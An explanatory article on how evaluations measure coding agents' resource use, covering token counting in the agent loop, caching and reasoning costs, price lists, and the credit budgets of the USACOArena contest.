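# Measuring the resource use of coding agents: tokens, credits, model calls and submissions

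## How coding agents use resources and what evaluations count

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task in a loop. It runs tools such as a file editor or a test suite, reads the results, and acts again. For a long time, evaluations of coding agents reported only the share of tasks that the agent solved. Many now also report the resources it used, including the amount of text the model processed, the number of requests to the model, the number of solutions the agent submitted, and the amount charged. These figures measure different parts of the agent's work, and one can rise while another falls.

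The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, does everything else. It holds the system prompt, the tools and the rules for managing the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses. An evaluation therefore always measures a model together with its harness, even when a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

### One bug fix, call by call

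Anthropic's documentation illustrates its harness with a small example in which a user requests a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The harness sends the model this request along with the system prompt and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them, gets three failures and adds the output to the conversation. The second call sends this longer conversation to the model, which responds with tool calls to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third call, the model edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth, it writes a closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

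An LLM call, or step, is one request to the model and its reply. The bug fix took four calls but five tool actions, since a reply may contain more than one action. Anthropic uses "turn" for one pass through the loop, whereas OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses it for everything between the user's message and the final reply. The same bug fix is therefore four turns under Anthropic's definition and one under OpenAI's.

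Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Every call has a count of both: input tokens for what the model reads, output tokens for its reply. Input dominates, and the loop explains why. Codex sends the entire conversation again with each call, as Bolin describes, so the model goes through the opening instructions, every file and every test result each time. Suppose the opening prompt has P tokens and each call adds d tokens of replies and tool results. Then n calls read, in total,

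nP + d · n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With an opening prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per call, the four calls of the bug fix would read 52,000 tokens, although the conversation has only reached 16,000 by the last of them. Forty calls would read 1.96 million. Real runs depart from the formula, because tool results vary in length and because harnesses replace older messages with a summary when the conversation nears the model's limit.

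Usage records also show that coding agents send models far more tokens than they receive. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.1 million agent calls at the software company JetBrains and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight models on repository bugs and found that the average task consumed about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Most of the difference came from growth in input tokens.

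Providers return a token count with each reply, and evaluators add up the counts. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how harness changes affect an agent's quality, sums the usage data of every LLM call in the harness's log and counts tool actions from the same log. Such a sum can miss part of the work. For example, the main usage field in Anthropic's harness excludes subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for subtasks, so an evaluator who wants the full total has to read a different field.

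A submission is a solution that goes to the official grader. The example so far contains none, because the agent ran the tests twice only for its own information. An agent fixing a repository bug usually submits once, at the end, while an agent in a programming contest can submit, learn that its program failed, and try again.

To calculate the cost in money, the evaluator multiplies the number of tokens of each type by the price per token and adds up the results. A benchmark's own credits are also a weighted total, but they can include other actions, such as running a test.

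| Measure | Where evaluators take it | In the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens | Usage record of each reply | Four records, added together |
| LLM calls | Passes through the loop | 4 |
| Tool actions | Harness log | 5, of which 2 are test runs |
| Submissions | Official grader | None yet; 1 if a benchmark grades the fix |
| Money or credit | The counts above and a price list | One total |

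A run is one attempt by a fixed setup at a task or set of tasks, and a rerun repeats it with nothing changed. Bai and colleagues gave each model four runs at every problem, since the same setup can take a different path each time. Evaluators often add a budget cap, a limit on money, credit, calls or time at which they stop the run. Caps are rarely exact. Anthropic's harness checks spending against the cap only after a reply arrives, so a run can overshoot by the cost of that reply, and by more if subagents are still working. The research group Epoch AI caps tokens instead. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page sets limits of 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached reads, and a model that passes either must submit its work as it stands. This kind of cap can change the success rate as well as the cost, because the grader then receives unfinished work.

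SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on that page, has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which software engineers reviewed to remove unfair tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the repository, and it succeeds only if its change passes tests it never sees (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

*Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes resource limits part of the task. In its contest, USACOArena, each agent has a fixed credit budget for solving 12 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. Agents are ranked by score, and the agent that used less credit wins a tie.

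### Why success rates fell short

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued against reporting success alone. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so a developer can raise a success rate by asking again. If a task includes example tests, the developer can keep sampling until a solution passes them. Kapoor and colleagues cited AlphaCode, an earlier code-writing system, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million.

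They then tested three elaborate agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These agents debug their own code, search through alternative solutions or reflect on what went wrong. The baselines were much simpler. One called the model up to five times until its code passed the example tests. Another did the same while gradually raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. A third began with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

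Over five runs each, the best of the elaborate agents was not significantly more accurate than the baseline with rising temperature. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than that baseline, and LATS cost over 50 times more. None of the papers introducing these three agents reported running cost as a main result.

HumanEval is easy, and Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and self-correction are worthwhile on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench. Either way, if retrying can raise accuracy, readers can't tell from a success rate alone whether an agent is better designed or just cost more to run.

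Fifteen months later, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) still found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that evaluations rarely reported costs. They wrote shared evaluation software that automatically logs any agent's tokens and dollar costs, and used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Their leaderboard plots accuracy against both dollars and tokens. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, for instance, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

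Other leaderboards now report resource use too. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists token usage, cost and execution time beside the scores. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, converts logged usage into dollars with a frozen list of prices, so that later price changes do not distort the comparison. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* table, last updated in September 2026, ranks Claude Opus 5 first. It solved 97.00% of tasks and averaged $1.29, 1.09 million tokens and just under ten minutes per task. The next two models score within a percentage point of it, so cost is one of the few remaining columns that could help a reader choose among the three.

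OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of two problems. It had found faults in 59.4% of the 138 difficult tasks it audited, and signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the benchmark's tasks or solutions in training. A model that remembers a fix may need less searching to reach it, so this exposure could lower measured resource use as well as raise scores.

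Evaluations still vary in how much they report about resource use. When *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of agents at the command line, the leaderboard listed 101 agents but lacked the detail needed to track what each run cost.

### The audit of twelve benchmark papers

The papers that introduced the benchmarks disclosed less than the leaderboards do. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, audited twelve of them in May 2026. Eight covered agent benchmarks, and four covered older, static tests in which a model simply answers questions. One auditor scored each paper as absent, partial or disclosed on five fields: benchmark identity, harness, inference settings, cost, and a breakdown of failures. For full marks on cost, the audit's codebook requires input and output token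 counts, a dollar figure at a stated rate, or elapsed time.

Of the twelve papers, only the one on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, got full marks on cost. The papers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval got partial credit. All eight agent papers, including SWE-bench, scored zero.

AgentBench, a collection of eight environments for agents, came closest. It reported roughly 4,000 and 13,000 calls for inference. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered giving partial credit but decided against it because their rules require tokens or dollars. The arithmetic of the loop supports their decision. With the illustrative numbers used above, the first call of a run reads 10,000 tokens and the fortieth reads 88,000, so the number of calls doesn't determine the amount of processing.

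However, the ruling is weaker than the reasoning behind it. An appendix to the audit allows partial credit for a call count reported as a structured number, and AgentBench arguably qualifies. The auditor's treatment of training figures also seems inconsistent. MBPP got full marks for disclosing the computation and carbon emissions of training, while SWE-bench got no credit for its training figures because it didn't report the cost of running the models.

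Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their work a pilot and acknowledge that a second auditor could change two or three scores. They also looked only at the paper that introduced each benchmark, not at results others published later. GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, scores zero on cost in the audit, yet the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tracks costs for it. The audit is therefore good evidence that cost was not part of these benchmarks' original design, but weak evidence about what evaluators report today.

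### Three questions behind a resource figure

Readers may want to know what a user pays, how much computation the agent used, or how the agent behaves, but a single resource figure seldom measures all three.

For people choosing a product, Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluators should report cost in dollars and not use a proxy. Their example was a chart from Mistral, a French AI company, which used the number of active parameters (the part of a model that works on each token) as its measure of cost. The chart made Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, but it cost twice as much on one hosting service. Because prices change and differ between providers, they advised evaluators to publish token counts as well, so that anyone can recompute the bill. These dollar figures still apply only to people who pay by the token, and many users have a subscription instead, as Artificial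 Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page notes.

It is harder to tell from outside how much computation an agent used. Token totals are a fair guide mainly within a single model, and only where the evaluator lists cached tokens separately. A large model uses more computation per token than a small one of the same design. With caching, providers charge less for text they have recently processed. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that this lowers the bill but not the number of tokens processed. Bolin describes caching as the reuse of computation from an earlier call, so a cached token also takes the provider less work.

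The number of calls, which the audit rejected as a measure of cost, is useful evidence of how an agent works through a task. Such behavior can be studied without a price list. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compared several agent settings on the same measures. Two of them solved 71.6% and 71.4% of tasks, but the median task took 33 steps in one and 17 in the other. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's more expensive runs at a problem contained more repeated views and edits of the same file.

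The JetBrains data give little support for judging engineers by their token spending, as some companies do. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks and found that when an engineer's token spending doubled from one week to another, the number of commits (recorded changes to the code) was only about 10% higher. They concluded that token spending measures how much engineers work through agents, not the value of the work.

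*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that benchmarks publish the parts as well as the total. For each task, its list includes success, the actual bill, tokens of each type, turns, tool calls, retries and failures, along with the rule evaluators used to exclude any retries or failures.

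## Counting tokens and converting them to money

The formula for total input in the bug-fix example adds up what each call reads. The first call reads the opening prompt of P tokens, and each later call reads d tokens more than the one before, so call number k reads P + (k − 1)d tokens. Over n calls, the opening prompt contributes nP. The added text contributes nothing to the first call, d to the second, 2d to the third and (n − 1)d to the last. The whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 add up to n(n − 1)/2, which gives the total:

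nP + d · n(n − 1)/2

If an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt, adds 1,500 tokens per call and resends the whole context each time, 40 calls use 1.37 million input tokens. The opening prompt accounts for 200,000 of these and the added text for 1.17 million. Eighty calls use 5.14 million input tokens, 3.75 times as many.

The timing of a large tool result matters for the same reason. If the agent prints a 10,000-token log during its fifth call, the model reads that log in each of the 35 calls that follow, which adds 350,000 tokens. The same log printed during the 38th call adds only 20,000, because two calls remain.

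*FlowPlan* reports two repairs of the same bug, which allow a rough check of the formula. Claude Code needed 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens without extra tools for planning the repair, and 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens with them. The longer run therefore made 2.9 times as many calls and used 5.1 times as many tokens. If tokens grew in proportion to calls, the token ratio would also be 2.9, and if they grew with the square of the calls, it would be about 8.7. The formula has both a linear and a quadratic term, so it predicts a ratio between these two values. The extra tools also changed the opening prompt, so the comparison can't test the formula exactly.

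### The price of a 40-call run

Providers publish their prices per million tokens. The caching discount applies only to the part of a call that repeats the beginning of a recent one, so a bill can contain three kinds of input: uncached input, cache writes (new text that the provider processes and stores) and cache reads (stored text that it uses again). Let U, W, R and O be the numbers of uncached input, cache-write, cache-read and output tokens, and let each p be the matching price per million. The cost in dollars is

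(U · p_U + W · p_W + R · p_R + O · p_O) / 1,000,000

Each input token must fall into exactly one of the first three groups.

Suppose the model in the 40-call run above also writes 500 output tokens per call, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million cached tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Only 63,500 of the 1.37 million input tokens are new when the model reads them, and the rest are repeated from earlier calls.

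| Part of the run | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 63,500 | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Repeated input | 1,306,500 | $3.92 | $0.39 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total | 1,390,000 | $4.41 | $0.88 |

Caching lowers the cost by 80% here. The cost still grows faster than the number of calls, but less steeply than without caching. An 80-call run costs $16.02 without caching and $2.48 with it, which is still 2.8 times the cached cost of a 40-call run. From about the 30th call onwards, the repeated input has cost more in total than the output, even though each output token costs 50 times as much as a cached input token.

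The table leaves out charges for writing to the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Reading the text back normally costs a tenth of the input price, so five-minute storage saves money after one reuse and one-hour storage after two. At these rates, the 40-call run would cost $0.93 with five-minute storage and $1.07 with one-hour storage.

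With five-minute storage, if a slow test suite delays the 40th call by six minutes, the stored text expires and the provider has to process and store the whole conversation again. The 62,000 tokens that would have cost $0.02 as cache reads now cost $0.23, which raises the cost of the run by almost a quarter. A harness that rewrites earlier messages can also lose the discount, because the new call no longer begins with the stored text.

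The discount for cache reads varies more than it used to. In October 2025, Anthropic's price page listed cache reads at 10% of the input price for all its models. Its current page lists them at 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Charges for cache writes have also changed. GPT-5 had no write charge when Bai and colleagues priced it, whereas the mathematics paper *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists a write charge of $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Sol, 25% more than the model's normal input price. An evaluator who uses last year's formula with this year's prices can therefore omit the cost of cache writes.

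*PCF All The Way Down* also reports the AI usage behind the paper itself. Drafting and correcting the text took 45.1 million tokens of Claude Opus 5.5 and cost $15.92. Cache reads made up 98% of those tokens and, at Anthropic's rate of $0.20 per million, cost $8.88, or 56% of the bill. They would have cost twice as much under the old rule of a tenth of the input price.

### Where the money goes in a repair

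Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of running one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They sorted its calls into five phases of work.

| Phase | Work | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Planning, preparing the environment, reproducing the bug | 10.0% |
| Explore | Searching the code, reading files, finding the cause | 30.4% |
| Fix | Editing and debugging | 33.5% |
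| Validate | Running tests and checking for new faults | 16.6% |
| Closeout | Final checks, cleanup and summary | 9.5% |

Cache reads were the largest category in every phase, both in tokens and in dollars. Output was minor in every phase, but its share was largest in Setup, where the model wrote long plans.

Costs were less smooth than these averages in a single run from the study, in which the agent fixed a bug in the astronomy library astropy in 31 calls. The cost of cache reads rose slowly from call to call, but the expensive calls were those that produced or brought in new text. Output was the largest cost in the first call, when the agent planned its work, and in the last, when it summarised the fix. New input was the largest cost in calls 10, 23 and 28, when the agent opened a test file or ran tests. A developer who wants to lower the bill can therefore target both the steady cost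 of rereading the conversation from cache and the individual results that lengthen it.

Bai and colleagues' cost formula for Claude appears to charge for cache writes twice. It calculates uncached input by subtracting cache reads from total input, then adds the cost of cache writes. If the total already includes cache writes, they are counted in both terms. There is some sign of this in the results, where uncached input and cache writes track each other closely in every phase. In *FlowPlan*'s records of Claude Code, by contrast, the average repair with Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of repository tasks, had about 300 uncached tokens and 63,600 cache writes. Removing a double charge would increase cache reads' share of the cost, so the main finding would stand.

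For GPT-5, the formula prices cached input at a fifth of the normal rate, but the prices quoted just above it ($1.25 for normal input and $0.125 for cached input) make it a tenth. If the study used this formula, it overstated the cost of GPT-5, which was already one of the cheaper of its eight models.

### The same text in different tokens

The amount of text in a token varies between model families, because each has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability, measured an average of 3.1 characters per token for English text in Claude 4.7 and 4.8, against about 4.2 to 4.8 in other models. The same English text therefore takes 35% to 55% more tokens in these versions of Claude. The ratio for source code may differ, because code has more symbols and indentation than prose.

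Tokenizers can also change between versions of a model. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, an analysis by OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many AI providers, found 32% to 45% more tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6. The analysis compared each model's token counts with those of OpenRouter's own tokenizer on real traffic, so the two models had not processed identical texts. It also cites a direct test by the software developer Simon Willison, who found about 46% more tokens on system prompts.

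Claude Sonnet 5 brought a similar change of tokenizer. Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that the same text produces about 30% more tokens than with Sonnet 4.6. If every token count rises by 30%, so does every term of the cost formula, with or without caching. At Sonnet 4.6's rates of $3 and $15, the 40-call run would go from $0.88 to $1.15. At Sonnet 5's introductory rates of $2 and $10, with cache reads at $0.20, it would cost $0.76. The new model was therefore 13% cheaper for the same text, although its rates were a third lower.

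Dollar costs account for these differences, because each provider's price applies to its own tokens. Token totals do not, so *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that use a web browser, compares token counts only between runs of the same model.

### Reasoning that users pay for but don't see

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Providers usually hide some or all of this text but charge for it as output. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that chooses a model for each request, GPT-5-nano produced an average of 272 output tokens per query, of which 66 were visible. Qwen-3.5-9B produced an average of 299, all visible. Counting only the visible tokens would make GPT-5-nano look more than four times as concise as Qwen-3.5-9B, although their totals are close.

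On question-answering tests, hidden reasoning often accounts for most of the tokens a model generates. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that in runs with reasoning switched on, a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens went to reasoning. The share depends on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next setting.

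Input makes up more of the cost in long coding runs because they repeat so much of it, but hidden reasoning can still raise the total a great deal. If the model in the 40-call run wrote 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens per call on top of its 500 visible tokens, the cost with caching would rise from $0.88 to $2.08, even if the harness left that reasoning out of the input to later calls.

Evaluators can overestimate or underestimate costs because providers report token counts differently. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, had to calculate costs separately for each provider. For Google's Gemini models, it charged for both answer tokens and thinking tokens. For the model Terra, the reported output already included reasoning tokens, so adding a separate reasoning count would have charged for them twice. Terra's reported input also included cached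 tokens, which the study subtracted before applying the full input price.

An evaluator may pay for reasoning without having asked for it. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that Sonnet 5 runs at high effort and varies how much reasoning it does when a request specifies neither the effort nor the thinking setting. Evaluators therefore need to report the effort setting with any cost figure for a reasoning model.

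### Missing and estimated counts

Some harnesses don't record everything the formula needs. *NatureBench* (2026), which asks coding agents to match or beat methods from 90 papers in Nature-family journals, had exact counts for all input but only some output. The input counts came from the harness or the provider and included uncached tokens, cache reads and cache writes. The output counts were exact for Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini, but the output logs were incomplete for other companies' models, which ran inside Claude Code. *NatureBench* estimated those models' output from the text the agents wrote, at four characters per token, and marked the estimates and the resulting costs with an asterisk.

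The asterisks are good practice, but the pricing of cached input seems to be a larger source of uncertainty. NatureBench gives Kimi K2.6 an average of 13.32 million input tokens, 85,000 estimated output tokens and a cost of $12.99. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biological image analysis, lists that model's prices per million tokens as $0.95 for input, $0.16 for cached input and $4.00 for output. Charging all the input at the full price gives $12.65, and the output adds $0.34, for a total of $12.99. NatureBench therefore appears to have applied no caching discount to Kimi, perhaps because the logs didn't separate its cached tokens. If 95% of the input had come from the cache, the cost would have been about $3.00. An error of 50% in the estimated output would change the cost by only $0.17.

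By contrast, the row for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists 11.34 million input tokens and a cost of only $0.15. At the prices Pan and colleagues recorded for the same model from another provider, the output alone would cost $0.16. The 87-fold gap between Kimi and DeepSeek is not a reliable measure of the two models' relative efficiency.

Pan and colleagues publish the source of each harness's token count. Claude Code reports a total at the end of a run, while Codex reports usage during the run. For three of the 48 Codex runs, they estimated the count from the number of characters. They left missing counts out of the medians, which is safer than treating them as zero but can still bias the result. The time limit had cut off the three runs with no count at all, so the medians may leave out some of the runs that used the most tokens.

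The costs reported for Claude Code came from the provider's bill, because that harness spreads a run over several sessions and adding up the token counts on the user's machine missed part of the work. A bill is usually the best evidence of what a run cost, but it may not show which call or tool result was responsible for the cost.

Model calls made outside an agent's main loop are easy to leave out of a token count. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand people from long records of conversation, reports that Claude's logs omitted the calls that summarise a conversation when it grows too long. On one task, these calls would have added about 4.5% to the token count. Fifteen failed Codex calls also had no usage data. Claude processed about 31 times as many tokens as Codex at the same score, so both gaps are small by comparison. They would matter if the two agents differed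 by only 5%.

Costs of $0 also need care. *ReproBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce security flaws in software, had usage traces for 369 of its 450 runs and reports an average cost of $0.89. Two of its models were free at the time, so their runs enter the average at $0 even though they consumed tokens. *PCF All The Way Down*, which had no price for Claude Fable 5.1, handles a similar problem better by labeling that model's work "unpriced".

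One of those unpriced entries is a review of the draft that used 498,610 tokens, with no breakdown by type. Anthropic charged $0.25 per million cache reads and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, so the review could have cost anywhere from $0.12 to $24.93, depending on the mix. The true figure is probably near the low end because agents reread so much, but we can't confirm that from the record.

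### Choosing a price list

After counting the tokens, the evaluator has to choose which prices to apply. List prices can fall from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a million input tokens at $10 for Fable 5.1 and $8 for Fable 5.2, and a million output tokens at $50 and $40. A run can also cost less on a newer version when input and output prices stay the same. *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026), a price guide from the software vendor eesel AI, lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at the same $10 and $50, but cache reads fall from $1.00 per million tokens on Fable 5 to $0.25 on Fable 5.1. The 40-call run would cost $2.94 on Fable 5 and $1.96 on Fable 5.1, before any charge for cache writes.

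Although Anthropic's rate card specifies that "promotional pricing is not a list price", the date a promotion ends can change. Anthropic had planned to end Sonnet 5's introductory price on 31 August, but eesel AI found it still in force in September. Pan and colleagues likewise used $2 and $10 for the model. An evaluator who had followed the announcement and applied $3 and $15 to September runs would have overstated the cost by 50%.

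A model can have several prices at the same time. Anthropic's rate card lists Claude Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens for standard use, $5 for batch processing (requests that can wait) and $11 for standard processing restricted to the United States. NatureBench uses standard list prices and leaves out promotions, batch rates and regional surcharges. This makes its figures easier to compare, though some buyers would pay more or less.

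Some providers also charge more for very long inputs. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* records higher rates for Gemini Pro when a request exceeds 200,000 input tokens. At the growth rate in the example above, an agent would exceed that limit on its 132nd call. To apply such a surcharge, the evaluator needs the size of each call as well as the total for the run. NatureBench had to ignore OpenAI's long-input surcharges because the Codex logs contained only totals.

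*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) also ignores these surcharges, but states which way the omission probably biases the result. The paper compares Codex CLI with its own harness, in which the model writes the program that controls the agent. Codex had much longer conversations on average, so leaving out the surcharge was more likely to favor Codex in the cost comparison. Stating the likely direction of the bias is more useful to a reader than a general warning that costs are approximate.

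Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through monthly plans as well as by the token. For subscribers, another run costs nothing extra until they reach their plan's usage limit. Artificial Analysis prices every run at current API rates, the per-token prices for developers, including charges for cache writes. Subscribers can therefore use its cost column to compare how heavily agents use a model, but not to predict their monthly bill. Bai and colleagues argue that flat fees suit chat services because most users consume a predictable number of tokens, whereas agents can consume large amounts even on simple problems. They expect charging by use to remain the most practical arrangement until providers can predict costs better.

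### When the cheaper model costs more

Buyers often choose between models by list price, which can lead them to pick the one that costs more to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight models on each of nine sets of questions, taking list price as the sum of the input and output prices per million tokens. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

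Their results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, show the pattern in code. These are single requests, without an agent's loop.

| Model | List price, input plus output | Cost of 962 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $77.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $51.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $106.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $7.11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $37.43 |
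| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $162.59 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $5.07 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $2.40 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the third-lowest list price and the highest cost. It cost more than twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6, whose list price was almost nine times higher.

The main cause was hidden reasoning. On one mathematics problem that both models solved with visible answers of almost equal length, GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749. The Gemini answer cost about 2.5 times as much despite the lower price per token. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the costs as if reasoning were free, the average number of reversed pairs per question set fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. The match between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order, rose from 0.56 to 0.87.

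The largest reversal in the study, a factor of 28, is less informative than its size suggests because it compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without extended reasoning. The largest cost gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which both reasoned, was a factor of 6.2, and the model with the higher list price cost less. The effort settings also differed, with GPT-5.2 on high and GPT-5 Mini on medium. Other settings might remove some reversals and produce new ones.

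A May 2026 revision of the paper adds tasks for agents. Chen and colleagues now find reversals in 32% of comparisons across 12 sets of tasks. They also identify a second major cause, which is that some models needed up to ten times as many turns with the environment as others on the same task. Under the growth formula, each extra turn adds another reading of the conversation, so a long run can cancel out the savings from a low price per token.

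Newer models show the same effect. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, estimated that GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than Claude Opus 5 on all five platforms it tested, despite Astra's higher list prices, because Astra used fewer input and output tokens. The estimate assumes that 90% of every model's input came from the cache, which is lower than the 96% to 98% of all tokens that *FlowPlan* measured for Claude Code. At the illustrative prices above, raising the cached share of input from 90% to 98% would lower the cost of input by 38%, so such an estimate could overstate the cost of a model with an unusually high cache share.

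Using fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a lower bill either. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra used 88.8 million tokens and cost $234.63 per attempt, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 210.7 million and cost $105.08. Astra averaged $2.64 per million tokens and Fable $0.50. At Fable's list prices, its average could be that low only if at least 96% of its tokens were cache reads.

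## Credit budgets that combine tokens, tests and time

Besides tokens, an agent uses test runs, outside help and time. An evaluator can convert all of these to one unit and limit the total. USACOArena, the programming contest for agents, does this with credits.

### The rules of USACOArena

Each contest has three problems at each of four levels. A Bronze problem is worth 1 point, Silver 2, Gold 5 and Platinum 10, so a perfect score is 54. A program earns points only if it passes every hidden test. Each agent has a limit of 20 million credits.

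The contest proceeds in turns. The server sends the agent its score, its consumed credit and the current rankings. The agent replies with one of five actions: view a problem, buy a hint, test code, submit a solution or stop. Zhou and colleagues set these charges:

| Item | Charge in credits |
|---|---|
| Model inference | Depends on the tokens used and the model's API price |
| Hint | 500, 1,000 or 1,500, depending on the type |
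| Test of the agent's own code | 10 |
| Elapsed time | α per unit of time |
| Wrong submission | Penalty of 100 |

The hint that uses the fewest credits contains general advice on contest strategy. A textbook passage uses 1,000 credits, and a similar problem with its solution uses 1,500. The penalty is the same whether a submission gives a wrong answer, crashes, fails to compile or exceeds the time or memory limit.

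Let C_action be the credits for inference, hints and tests, and T the time since the run began. The run can continue only while

C_action + αT ≤ C_limit

The total that breaks ties also includes penalties:

C_consumed = C_action + αT + C_penalty

Penalties count only in this second total, so they never bring a run closer to its end. An agent that is short of credit therefore has a small incentive to skip its own tests and submit directly to the official grader. Both actions require an LLM call, but running a test uses additional budget and a rejected submission doesn't.

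Zhou and colleagues set α to 0 when they compared models, because network delays differ between commercial services, so time used no credits in their main results. Their default configuration lists no value for α, although the choice could decide a contest. In a separate experiment with teams of Codex agents, the most cautious team took 300 minutes. With α at 500 credits per second, that time would use 9 million credits, almost half the limit. At 2,000 per second, time alone would exhaust the limit and end the run in under three hours.

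The list of charges has also changed. In a 2025 abstract, Zhou and colleagues described charges for every prompt, compilation, test or rollback. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they named tokens, local tests and elapsed time.

### From tokens to credits

Zhou and colleagues normalize the inference charge by API price, but their paper doesn't give the number of credits per dollar. The simplest conversion would multiply each token count by the dollar price per million tokens. A credit would then be a millionth of a dollar, and the limit would be $20.

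The published figures are plausible at that rate. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the easiest problem of the February 2025 contest in two calls for 104,275 credits, which would buy about 10,400 output tokens at its price of $10 per million. A somewhat different rate would also fit, so the rate is only an estimate.

The conversion rate between credits and dollars matters because tests, hints and penalties have fixed charges. If a credit is a millionth of a dollar, a test costs the same as one output token from Gemini, a wrong submission the same as 10, and the most expensive hint the same as 150. DeepSeek-V3's output tokens cost $1.10 per million, so for that model a wrong submission equals 91 output tokens and the hint about 1,360. Whatever the true rate, a fixed charge equals nine times as many output tokens for DeepSeek-V3 as for Gemini, so an agent's incentive to run a test or buy a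 hint depends on its model.

The paper's price list covers input and output but not cached input. If the contest charged the full price for repeated input, consumed credit would overstate the actual cost of long conversations. For example, the 40-call run priced earlier cost five times as much without caching as with it.

### What agents spent their credits on

The averages below come from the main comparison, in which Zhou and colleagues ran each of four contests five times.

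| Model | Score | Rank | Consumed credit | Spent on hints | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.00 | 1.30 | 13.76 million | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 9.39 | 1.70 | 4.71 million | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.61 | 4.00 | 11.73 million | 4.8% | 0.03% |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.33 | 4.35 | 7.25 million | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.11 | 5.70 | 0.19 million | 10.2% | 0.6% |
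| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.06 | 6.00 | 0.25 million | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.72 | 6.00 | 1.34 million | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.39 | 6.95 | 1.29 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

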